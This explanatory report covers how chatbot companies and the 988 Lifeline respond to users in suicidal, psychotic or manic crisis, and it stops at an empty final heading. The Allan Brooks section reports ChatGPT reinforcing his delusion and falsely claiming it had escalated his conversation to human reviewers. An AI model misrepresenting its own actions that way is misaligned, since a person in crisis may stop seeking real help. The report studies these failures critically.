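# How AI Companies Respond When a Chatbot User Appears to Be in Acute Mental Crisis

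## What an acute crisis is and what a chatbot company can do about one

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their users are suicidal, psychotic or manic when they write. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes these products as the default source of mental health support for many people in crisis, including people who have never seen a clinician. Search engines have responded to certain queries with a helpline number for over a decade. But a person can keep talking to a chatbot, for hours or over months, so the company that runs it has to decide in advance how it will behave during that time.

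### Suicidal crisis, psychosis and mania

An acute crisis is a state in which a person may soon come to serious harm through suicidal intent, psychosis or mania. Imminent risk is narrower and means that someone is judged likely to attempt suicide or harm another person very soon unless somebody acts. SAMHSA's *Model Definitions for Behavioral Health Emergency, Crisis, and Crisis-Related Services* (2025), guidance from the US government's mental health agency, makes a similar distinction. It counts people at imminent risk among those who need an emergency service that responds immediately, at any hour, and calls a problem "urgent" if it is not yet life-threatening but could become so without prompt attention.

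*Suicide*, a statistics page from the US National Institute of Mental Health, defines suicidal ideation as thinking about, considering or planning suicide, so the term covers both a passing wish to be dead and a worked-out plan. Clinicians distinguish degrees of ideation with tools such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured interview in which five yes-or-no questions yield a score for the most severe ideation. In the version used in the Swedish study *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, 0 means no ideation, 1 a wish to die, and 5 active thoughts with a specific plan and the intent to act on it. Planning and intent are separate, since a person can work out a method without meaning to use it, or mean to die without having a plan. The scale rates behaviour separately from thoughts. *Developmental predictors of suicide attempts from childhood to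 early adulthood*, a 15-year cohort study, lists the behaviour categories: preparatory acts, attempts that the person breaks off, attempts that something interrupts, and actual attempts. An attempt need not cause injury, but it does require at least some intent to die.

Intent also distinguishes suicidal behaviour from non-suicidal self-injury, in which people hurt themselves without wishing to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. The two often occur in the same person over time, and past self-injury is one of the better indicators of later suicide risk, but clinicians treat them differently. In dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for both, a therapist helps someone who self-injures learn other ways to get through distress, and may do more intensive safety planning with someone who is suicidal. A chatbot may have only the sentence "I want to hurt myself"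 to go on, which could mean either.

Far more people think about suicide than attempt it. NIMH reports that 14.3 million US adults had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, 4.6 million made a plan and 2.2 million made an attempt. About 424,000 of those who made an attempt, roughly one in five, had made no plan, so a safeguard triggered only by signs of a plan will miss some of the people it is meant to protect. The figures come from a survey that had an overall response rate of 11.3 percent and left out people in hospital and people who had no fixed address all year.

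The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* quotes definitions of psychosis, which alters a person's thinking, beliefs, perception, feelings and motivation, and mania, which brings grandiose ideas, more energy and less need for sleep. Someone in either state may not present it as a problem. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. Such a message doesn't ask for help or mention death, and OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might take it for play and reinforce it by asking curious questions.

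A person's risk can also rise and fall, sometimes within a single conversation, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, and nobody can predict with any certainty who will attempt suicide. They quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some people whom clinicians rate as low risk soon act on suicidal thoughts they never voiced, while others are still labelled "high risk" after the distress has passed and can come to harm in the institutions meant to protect them. Because of such errors, some in the field doubt that sorting people by risk level is worth doing at all.

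Much of what clinicians do for a suicidal person does not depend on accurately predicting what the person will do. A safety plan is a short list that the clinician and the person write together. SAMHSA's version covers the person's warning signs, ways of coping alone, people and places that offer distraction, family or friends who can help, professionals and crisis lines to contact, and steps to make the surroundings safer. A crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, is a phone, text or chat service where trained people respond to those in distress. When a helper has to refer someone elsewhere, good practice is a warm handoff, in which the helper connects the person directly to the next helper while the person is present. Chatbots most often tell the person to call 988, which is neither a safety plan nor a warm handoff.

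### How many users are in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) provides the best-known figures. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The shares of messages were 0.05 percent for suicidal ideation or intent and 0.01 percent for psychosis or mania. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the user percentages would count them twice.

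To get these numbers, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to how each kind of distress appears in a conversation, and had outside clinicians review its definitions. It then estimated how much of ChatGPT's live traffic matched them. OpenAI also keeps sets of test conversations chosen for their difficulty, but these don't measure prevalence. It explained in a later system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, that live measurements can show how common a risk is, while the tests come closer to a worst case.

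Counting anything this rare is hard. OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that belong in the category (called positive predictive value in medicine), and recall, the share of conversations in the category that the system flags. A system loose enough to find most of the real cases will also flag people who are not at the risk in question, and when nearly everyone is well, these false positives can outnumber the correct flags. Small changes in method therefore shift the estimate a good deal, and OpenAI warned that its numbers might change materially. The post gives neither the precision nor the recall behind them, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error for the 0.15 percent figure.

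The figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and ideation, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much a person in crisis writes. Someone who hides their intent, or who only says that everyone would be better off without them, may not appear in the user figure. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT's users are worse off than other people, because the survey covers American adults over a whole year, while OpenAI counted what users worldwide typed in a week.

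The percentages represent large numbers of people. OpenAI (2025) reported that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week in October 2025, which means about 1.2 million users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion, which may include users of products other than ChatGPT. If the 2025 percentages still applied to all of them, which is very uncertain after a year of new models and new users, the two groups would number 1.8 million and 840,000. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), from that same September, still used the estimates from the previous autumn.

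### What a company can see

A company can look for signs of crisis in a single message, a whole conversation, several conversations, or everything attached to an account. A single message is the easiest to check, usually with a classifier, a small model that flags text matching a category such as possible suicide risk. This works for plain statements but misses much else. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a November 2025 assessment by the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, who posed as teenagers in distress and found that leading chatbots handled explicit crisis messages better than before. The chatbots still missed symptoms that emerged gradually, because they treated each message on its own.

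Longer memory helps with this but creates other problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes that a special model writes about earlier signs of danger so that ChatGPT can take them into account in later chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that the company keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious safety concern. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluations. That is a good score, but an error in a note could still affect how ChatGPT treats someone in an unrelated conversation. People also may not expect anyone to keep a record of their worst moments.

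Even a full account history leaves out most of what a clinician would ask for. Previous suicide attempts and self-injury are the most reliable indicators of future risk, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that most AI systems have no access to that history and no safe way to request it under American health privacy law. The company may not know who the user is, since people can use ChatGPT without logging in and can lie about their age. It needs only the user's country to choose a helpline, but an ambulance crew needs an address, which the conversation may never mention.

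Clinicians also take on a legal duty of care, with enforceable rules about when they must act and when they may break confidentiality. Chatbot companies have taken on no equivalent role toward their users, and American law does not protect what people tell a chatbot as it does medical records. A user in crisis therefore has less assurance than a patient that someone will step in and that what they said will stay private.

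### From changed replies to the police

The measures open to a company run, from least to most intrusive, roughly as follows.

1. The company trains the model to change its replies, so that it withholds dangerous information, acknowledges the person's distress and steers them toward help.
2. The app shows a reminder to take a break during a long session, which the user is free to ignore.
3. A time limit stops the session whether or not the user wants to go on.
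4. The chatbot refers the user to a crisis line, or the app does so in a crisis banner, a notice separate from the reply.
5. Trained staff read a conversation that a classifier has flagged and decide whether to act, a step known as human review.
6. The company alerts a person whom the user chose beforehand, as ChatGPT's opt-in Trusted Contact feature does.
7. The company refers the case to the police, who may go to the user's home.

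This order depends mostly on who finds out about the crisis. A company can change the chatbot's reply, show a reminder, set a time limit or give a phone number without anyone else finding out. Human review lets a stranger read the conversation, an alert reaches someone the user will have to face afterwards, and the police can use force. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its reviewers might alert law enforcement to an imminent threat to other people, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement.

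Less intrusive measures can still do harm. Ending a conversation reveals nothing about the user to anyone else, but Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may amount to abandoning them and so harm them. Companies' policies differ on this. In the published policies they compared in February 2026, Google redirected high-risk users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI had ChatGPT keep talking and offer calming exercises.

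Such measures differ in what triggers them, which may be a user's plain statement, a classifier's score, a timer, or a human judgement. They also differ in who learns of them, whether the user agreed, and the user's state of mind at the time. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her suicide support groups liked the idea of naming a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. That is a different kind of consent from tapping a screen in the middle of a crisis. Speed varies too, since a reply can change within seconds but a reviewer needs time to read. Some measures are also easier to undo than others. A user can close a banner but cannot make a relative forget a mistaken alert.

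The last question is what evidence there is that the measure helps. Much of the published material is about something else. OpenAI's figures from October 2025, for example, show how often ChatGPT's replies met the company's own guidelines. The company gave no data on whether the people who received those replies then called anyone or were safer a week later.

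## How the 988 Lifeline decides when to send help

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the service that chatbots most often recommend to American users, has a written policy on when counsellors should send emergency services to someone, with or without that person's agreement. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, describes the Lifeline as a network of more than 200 independent centres. SAMHSA funds and oversees the network, and the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers it. The Lifeline routed about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to its centres between July 2022, when the 988 number opened, and September 2025.

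### From the first question to the follow-up call

A call normally goes to a centre near the caller's approximate location, where counsellors know the local clinics and crisis teams. If nobody answers within about two minutes, the system passes the call to a national backup centre, whose counsellors know less about services near the caller. As of March 2026, the system still routed texts by area code, so someone who had moved and kept an old number could reach a counsellor in the wrong state.

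The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide, whatever the person wants to talk about. The Lifeline last revised the policy in June 2024 and was due to review it in May 2026. The Lifeline's supplementary guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, says counsellors should ask whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The answer to the second question tells the counsellor whether there is time for a conversation. Counsellors can use their own words, but they should ask within roughly the first five minutes of a call, or the first five to seven messages of a chat.

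If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor does a safety assessment covering desire, intent, capability and buffers. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) lists the signs of each. Desire includes hopelessness, psychological pain and feeling trapped or alone. Intent includes a stated intention to die, a plan, preparations, or an attempt already under way. Capability includes past attempts, intoxication, access to means and being out of touch with reality. Buffers are whatever might keep the person from attempting suicide, such as someone who can be with them now, plans for the future, a sense of purpose, or mixed feelings about dying.

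The Lifeline adapted this scheme from the interpersonal theory of suicide. In its model, desire is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk if either intent or capability is absent. A person who has all three may be in immediate danger even if they have strong reasons to live. Buffers matter most when someone wants to die and has either the intent or the capability, but not both.

Counsellors cover these items in conversation rather than reading them out as a checklist. After making contact and establishing that the person is safe for the moment, they listen to the person's account and ask about whatever is missing, while trying to calm the situation. They then work out a safety plan together, which should be based on what the person has said. If someone mentions that the danger comes late at night, for example, the plan needs to cover what they will do and whom they can reach at that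 hour.

If someone needs another helper after the call, the counsellor can arrange a warm handoff. For example, when a relative or friend calls about someone else, the guide suggests a three-way call with the person at risk or, sometimes, the professional who treats them. The counsellor ends the conversation by offering follow-up if the person needs it, usually another call from the centre to see how they are.

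### What the policy requires at imminent risk

Under the guide, the counsellor judges from the information gathered whether someone is at imminent risk. A desire and intent to die, together with the capability to act on them, may be enough to conclude that the person is.

Even then, the counsellor must first seek the person's cooperation and use the least invasive measure that can keep them safe. The person might agree to have a friend stay with them, travel to a hospital with a relative, or see a mobile crisis team, which visits people in the community to provide mental health support. The counsellor can request emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety despite these efforts, or when an attempt is already in progress. In those cases, the policy requires the counsellor to make the request "with or without"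 consent.

The Lifeline counts a dispatch as voluntary only if the person asked for it or agreed to it without coercion. Giving in after hearing that the police will come anyway does not count as agreement. Under the guide, counsellors should also explore whether the person has a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which people state, while well, how they want to be treated in a crisis.

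A centre must have a supervisor available to help counsellors with these decisions whenever it is open, and a colleague with no supervisory role doesn't meet the requirement. The policy says that counsellors should "ideally" get a supervisor's approval before requesting emergency services, so prior approval is recommended but not required. Mental Health Minnesota, one of the centres, tells counsellors in its *988 policies and procedures* to consult a supervisor "if available" when judging imminent risk.

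After every dispatch, voluntary or not, a supervisor must review what happened, ideally within 72 hours. The supervisor uses a form to assess whether the counsellor built rapport, tried to get consent and exhausted the other options. Centres must also confirm that the emergency services reached the person, and must seek a formal working relationship with the nearest 911 centre.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal*, a white paper from Vibrant (Drapeau, 2024), traces the Lifeline's policy on imminent risk partly to counsellors intervening too little. When researchers listened in on calls in 2003 and 2004, they found 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in six, and eight callers changed their minds. In the other 19, the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger.

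### How often counsellors send emergency services

The Lifeline has often said that fewer than 2 percent of calls lead to contact with emergency services. That figure includes people who wanted an ambulance. Drapeau found 38,759 dispatches in 1,968,317 calls (2.0 percent) at a group of centres that reported data between October 2019 and September 2023. The centres recorded 16,402 of these dispatches as involuntary (0.8 percent of all calls) and slightly more as voluntary. In the remaining dispatches, about one in seven, responders could not find the person.

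The rate is much higher among people counsellors consider to be in immediate danger. The most detailed source on this group is a 2016 study by Gould and colleagues, in which 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a questionnaire after each call where they judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The study covered 491 such calls between February and September 2012. Callers collaborated on at least one measure to keep themselves safe in 76.4 percent of these calls, and counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in 24.6 percent. The figures overlap because a caller could agree to one measure and refuse another.

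| Calls counted | Emergency services sent with the person's agreement | Sent without it |
|---|---|---|
| All calls at reporting centres, 2019–2023 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 491 calls judged to involve imminent risk, 2012 | 19.1% | 24.6% |
| 99 of those calls, with an attempt in progress | 30.3% | 47.5% |

In 39.1 percent of the 491 calls, counsellors reported that the danger had eased enough by the end for emergency services to be unnecessary. Almost all of those callers had agreed to something less invasive. Rapport between counsellor and caller also seems to have mattered. Counsellors acted without the caller's collaboration, usually by sending emergency services, in 18.2 percent of calls where the caller was engaged and 53.7 percent of calls where the caller was not. This doesn't prove that good rapport prevents rescues, because people in the greatest danger may also be the least able to talk.

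Volunteers also acted without the caller's collaboration more often than paid staff did, in 42.7 percent of their calls compared with 23.7 percent. But volunteers answered calls for an average of 6.6 hours a week and paid staff for 28.5, so the researchers could not separate the effect of volunteering from that of having less practice. Centres can differ even more. In 2007, according to Drapeau, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5 percent at one centre to 8.5 percent at another. Some of that gap may reflect who was calling, but some probably reflects different ideas of what "imminent" means.

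Nobody knows how many of these decisions were right. Gould and colleagues relied on counsellors' accounts and, for ethical and practical reasons, did not follow up with callers, so they could not tell whether people judged to be at imminent risk would have attempted suicide or whether sending help saved anyone. Counsellors also often lacked basic information. In nearly 40 percent of the calls, they did not know whether the person had attempted suicide before. Drapeau's figures also have weaknesses because centres recorded cases in different ways and the number reporting in this group fell from 92 to 20. He quotes the psychiatrist Robert Simon's warning that the word "imminence" creates certainty "where none exists".

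When a worried relative or friend calls, the counsellor may never speak to the person at risk. A later study by Gould's group, which Drapeau summarises, found that 58.1 percent of such calls involving imminent risk led to contact with emergency services. Such contact was more likely when it was unclear whether an attempt was already under way or might happen within hours.

### Whether crisis lines help

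Most studies of crisis lines ask people how they felt during or after the contact. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 437 suicidal callers, conducted an average of 13 days after their calls to 12 centres in 2020 and 2021. In the interviews, 97.7 percent said that the call had helped, and 88.1 percent said that it had stopped them from killing themselves, a little or a lot. But 40.8 percent had had suicidal thoughts again since the call.

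These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same people would have done without the call. People whose crisis had eased may also have been more willing to give an interview. Counsellors did not invite anyone who needed emergency services to take part, so the 88.1 percent figure covers only people whose calls did not lead to a dispatch and does not show what people who received a visit thought of it.

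In the study, callers who felt that the counsellor had listened, worked on problems with them and taken their safety seriously reported better results on every measure, including fewer returning suicidal thoughts. Callers who made a plan for future crises were more likely than those who didn't to say that the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves (73.4 percent against 57.1 percent), but having a plan had no clear link to whether suicidal thoughts returned. A referral to mental health services had no significant link to any of the three outcomes. These findings are correlations, and callers who liked the counsellor may have remembered the whole call more favourably.

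Gould and colleagues also cite a study of hospital emergency patients that had a comparison group. Patients who received safety planning with follow-up showed less suicidal behaviour and engaged more with treatment than those who received usual care. This is better evidence for safety planning than callers' opinions are, although hospital patients and callers are in rather different situations.

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes an earlier study in which 41.9 percent of 654 callers followed through after Lifeline counsellors referred them to health care. Among callers given a mental health referral, 59.6 percent of those with insurance used it, compared with 35.6 percent of those without. These callers had already spoken to a trained counsellor, so low uptake does not necessarily mean that the advice was wrong or badly given.

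The main study of follow-up calls, *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* by Gould, Lake and colleagues, drew on 550 callers and 41 counsellors at six centres. Of the callers interviewed, 80 percent believed the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6 percent said it had kept them safe. This study also had no comparison group of callers who received no follow-up, and it relied on callers' own judgement of the effect.

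The evidence for chat and text services is similar. In surveys that the 2025 paper summarises, two-thirds of suicidal users of the Lifeline's chat service called the conversation helpful, as did nearly 90 percent of texters to Crisis Text Line, a separate American service. On each service, though, only about half of the suicidal users felt less suicidal at the end. Most texters don't answer such surveys. In 2017, Crisis Text Line invited people from 251,260 conversations to respond, and 15 to 19 percent did, depending on the question.

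The systematic review found only two randomised trials of crisis-line effectiveness, and only one of them measured longer-term effects. Gould and Cross's *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training* reports a trial of ASIST, a training programme for counsellors. The centres received the training at different times, so the researchers could compare trained counsellors with those still waiting for it. They monitored 1,507 calls to 17 centres from 1,410 suicidal people in 2008 and 2009. Callers who spoke to trained counsellors were significantly more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call.

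The trial gives good reason to think that a counsellor's training affects a caller's state by the end of a call, but it did not compare calling with not calling. *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, a summary from the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, reports that trained counsellors were no more thorough than others in assessing risk and no better at showing empathy.

The only evidence here about deaths comes from a research letter published in April 2026, in which Vishal Patel and colleagues projected how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide after July 2022 if earlier trends had continued. The data ran from 1999 to 2024, according to HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides in Teens* (2026). AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, reported 35,529 deaths by the end of 2024, 11.0 percent fewer than the 39,901 the model predicted.

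A national before-and-after comparison has no control group, and much else changed in those years, including the course of the pandemic. The study's comparison between states is more persuasive. Suicide deaths fell 18.2 percent below the prediction in the states where answered 988 calls had risen most, compared with 10.6 percent in states with lower uptake. But states that expanded their call centres may also have improved other mental health services. Zero Suicides NH's *A Quiet Signal in the Data* adds that there was no similar significant change among older adults, and that the researchers do not claim to have proved causation. Even if 988 caused the decline, the study can't show whether emergency dispatches contributed to it.

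### The dispute over rescue without consent

Some crisis lines, such as Trans Lifeline, which is run by and for trans people, do not call emergency services unless the caller agrees. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that the national service has failed to provide safe, consensual care. It draws on the experiences of people who have sought help from hotlines, and calls for services to end interventions without consent and be open about what they do.

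The objection is partly that the visit itself can lead to injury or a forced hospital stay, and partly that fear of this outcome can keep people from calling. People with experience of crisis told Saltz and Leibowicz that some avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital, and that rescue is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41 percent worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement to them, and 40 percent worried that they would have to go to hospital. The poll didn't measure how many people in danger stayed away, or called and hid how they felt.

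In a public explanation of police involvement, the 988 Lifeline (2024) mainly argues that because it exists to prevent suicide, it must act when someone has begun an attempt or is about to, and no less invasive plan is possible. Data on callers give this argument some support. In the 2003–2004 study, a quarter of the callers who had begun an attempt changed their minds during the call, which suggests that a wish to die can pass quickly. Nearly a quarter of the imminent-risk callers in the 2012 data were intoxicated, and people who refuse help in that state may not stand by the refusal when sober.

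The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The Lifeline's earlier policy already warned that involuntary rescue could traumatise and stigmatise people and discourage them from seeking help again. Both sides want alternatives to the police, and the current policy requires centres to look for local options, such as mobile crisis teams. The Lifeline stopped using the term "active rescue" when it revised the policy in December 2022. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that the new policy was "not that different" in practice.

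The Lifeline and Trans Lifeline still disagree partly over a question of fact: how many people are saved by rescues without consent, and how many are deterred from calling. The more people these rescues save and the fewer they deter, the stronger the Lifeline's position is relative to Trans Lifeline's. The studies above measure neither number. Randomly withholding rescue from people who seem about to die would be unethical, so researchers may have to compare lines or regions with different rules. Better data would not settle the moral question of whether an adult who understands the consequences may refuse help, but it would show the harm that results from each answer.

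Other services fall between these positions. Samaritans, the helpline for the UK and Ireland, lists confidentiality and people's right to make their own decisions among its values. Crisis Text Line involves emergency services in fewer than 1 percent of conversations, compared with 2 percent for the Lifeline. But the two services reach different people, and Crisis Text Line works mainly by text, so the difference doesn't show that either is more cautious.

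Crisis Text Line also uses an algorithm to sort its queue, so that counsellors first answer the texters who appear to be at highest risk. If the algorithm ranks someone in danger too low, they may wait longer than they should. But a false positive only moves a person up the queue, and a human counsellor talks to them before anyone considers sending help. A company that called the police based on the same score would be using it for a far more consequential decision.

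### What a chatbot company can borrow

Several parts of a crisis call need only a conversation. A chatbot can ask directly whether someone is thinking about suicide, stay with them while they answer, and help them write a safety plan. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots could act like "gatekeepers", members of the public who learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and refer them to it. This seems reasonable because gatekeepers don't need to be clinicians. Research on callers suggests that asking and persuading deserve as much care as the referral.

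The rule that counsellors must ask everyone about suicide is harder to apply to chatbots. The Lifeline's guide bases this rule on the fact that the person has contacted a suicide prevention service. Most people open a chatbot for other reasons, and a company could hardly have it ask each of them about suicide within seven messages. The company therefore has to detect a possible crisis first, which a crisis line mostly doesn't need to do. The Lifeline's assessment is also designed for suicide and includes being out of touch with reality as only one item under capability, so it offers less guidance on a manic or psychotic user who has no wish to die.

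It's also unclear how much of the benefit depends on the counsellor being human. Callers in the 2025 study valued counsellors who made them feel less alone. A chatbot can produce the same sentences, but none of these studies tested whether they have the same effect when the person knows they are talking to a chatbot.

A chatbot has no supervisor to consult during a conversation, no agreement with the local 911 centre and no colleague who will phone the user the next day. A company could hire people to do this work, but they would still need to find the user. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, a study of helpline staff, found that the services needed at least a name and location before they could send help, and sometimes could not act because they had neither. As a precaution, two of the services kept personal details that young people had mentioned, without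 their explicit consent. The Lifeline often has a phone number to work from, but in some cases responders still never found the person.

Staff at a chatbot company who read a flagged conversation would also be in a weaker position than a counsellor on the phone, because they could not ask the two questions that begin a Lifeline call unless the company let them join the chat. They would be more like a counsellor taking a call from someone worried about a friend. In calls of that kind, counsellors were more likely to contact emergency services when they were unsure about a suicide attempt.

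## How ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis changed after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in Orange County, California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. According to Fortune (2025), his parents also allege that the systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety.

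Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a November court filing in which OpenAI said that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

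Both sides' numbers could be right, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line every time it recognises that a user is talking about suicide, and a classifier can flag the same messages without anyone reading them. In the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a description of its safeguards. It said that people review conversations in which users plan to harm others, but it mentioned no such review for users who might harm themselves. Someone in Adam's position therefore depended mostly on ChatGPT's replies.

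In the same account, OpenAI conceded that this protection can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, then after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI said that parts of the safety training "may degrade" but did not explain why. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so a long history of confiding and agreement can increasingly shape its later replies. Counting referrals does not show that a conversation was safe, because one with a hundred referrals can still contain harmful replies.

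On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', over the objections of one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that another judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits filed on October 14, which the organisation behind them expects to join the same proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that day, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe.

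### What ChatGPT told Allan Brooks

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which coordinated the lawsuits, also lists a case brought by Allan Brooks. His experience in May 2025 involved delusion rather than suicide. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission.

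*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) focuses on what happened after Brooks realised he had been misled. Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation, and ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally" for review. When he doubted this, it said his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later, it told him the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

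ChatGPT had written as if it had filed a report, but no report existed. It could not send a conversation to human reviewers or see whether an automatic system had flagged one. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcripts. After some automated screening, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it stored about him. He replied that he was reporting harm, not asking about personalisation, and asked to be put in touch with someone in the safety or legal team. Support then sent a general explanation of why chatbots make factual errors. Adler found no sign that anyone able to act had read the reports, even after several emails.

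A false promise of escalation is especially dangerous in a crisis, because a person who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler proposes that companies give the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features, regularly test whether it describes them honestly, and write that requirement into their rules for the product. OpenAI does not report any such test in its later posts about its improvements.

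Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but this doesn't establish that the company was running those tools on his conversations at the time. If the Raines' allegation about the 377 messages is correct, both cases involve conversations that software could identify as dangerous but that ChatGPT continued.

### How OpenAI rewrote the replies

OpenAI was already working on how ChatGPT replies to people in crisis before the Raines sued, so not every later change can be attributed to the lawsuit. It says it has trained its models to handle these conversations safely since early 2023. Classifiers also check what the model writes and block replies that break the rules. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI admitted that these classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of harmful text and let it through, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

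The most detailed description of the new method came in October 2025, in the taxonomies that OpenAI used to count sensitive conversations. They also define ideal and undesired replies, which differ for psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For example, ChatGPT should respond to a delusional user's fear without confirming the belief behind it. If a user says they prefer the chatbot to real people, it should encourage contact with others.

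More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, while others rated replies for safety or advised on the approach. OpenAI then post-trained the model. Post-training takes place after a model has learned to predict text. The developer typically shows the model examples of good replies, or scores the replies it produces, and adjusts it to give more replies of the preferred kind. OpenAI then measured the results and repeated the process where they fell short.

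The company published a sample reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges that the person is scared, says plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, and offers a grounding exercise using what the person can see, touch and hear. It then suggests contacting a professional, a friend or 988, and ends by asking what feels most frightening. Some of this resembles what a crisis counsellor would do, but the reply is long for someone who has just written "help me help me". A counsellor could stop after one sentence to find out how the person had taken it.

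OpenAI's second change, announced in September 2025, was to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. The company said that such models applied its safety guidelines more consistently. A router, a system that picks a model for each message, makes the switch even if the user has chosen another model. By October OpenAI was describing this as re-routing sensitive conversations to "safer models". Routing only helps when the router recognises the distress, and the router has the same difficulty with indirect messages as any other classifier.

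In May 2026, OpenAI made a third change by introducing safety summaries, which are notes about warning signs in a user's earlier chats. For example, a user might hint in one chat that they don't expect to be around much longer, then open a new chat a week later with a request that would seem harmless from anyone else. If ChatGPT saw only the second chat, it would have no reason for caution. With a note about the first, it can hold back dangerous details, try to calm the situation or steer the person toward something safer. Mental health professionals advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

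OpenAI limited this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It did not name psychosis or mania among the scenarios, although a delusion like Brooks's can build up over weeks. The notes would apparently not help a user whose grandiose beliefs involve no threat to anyone.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

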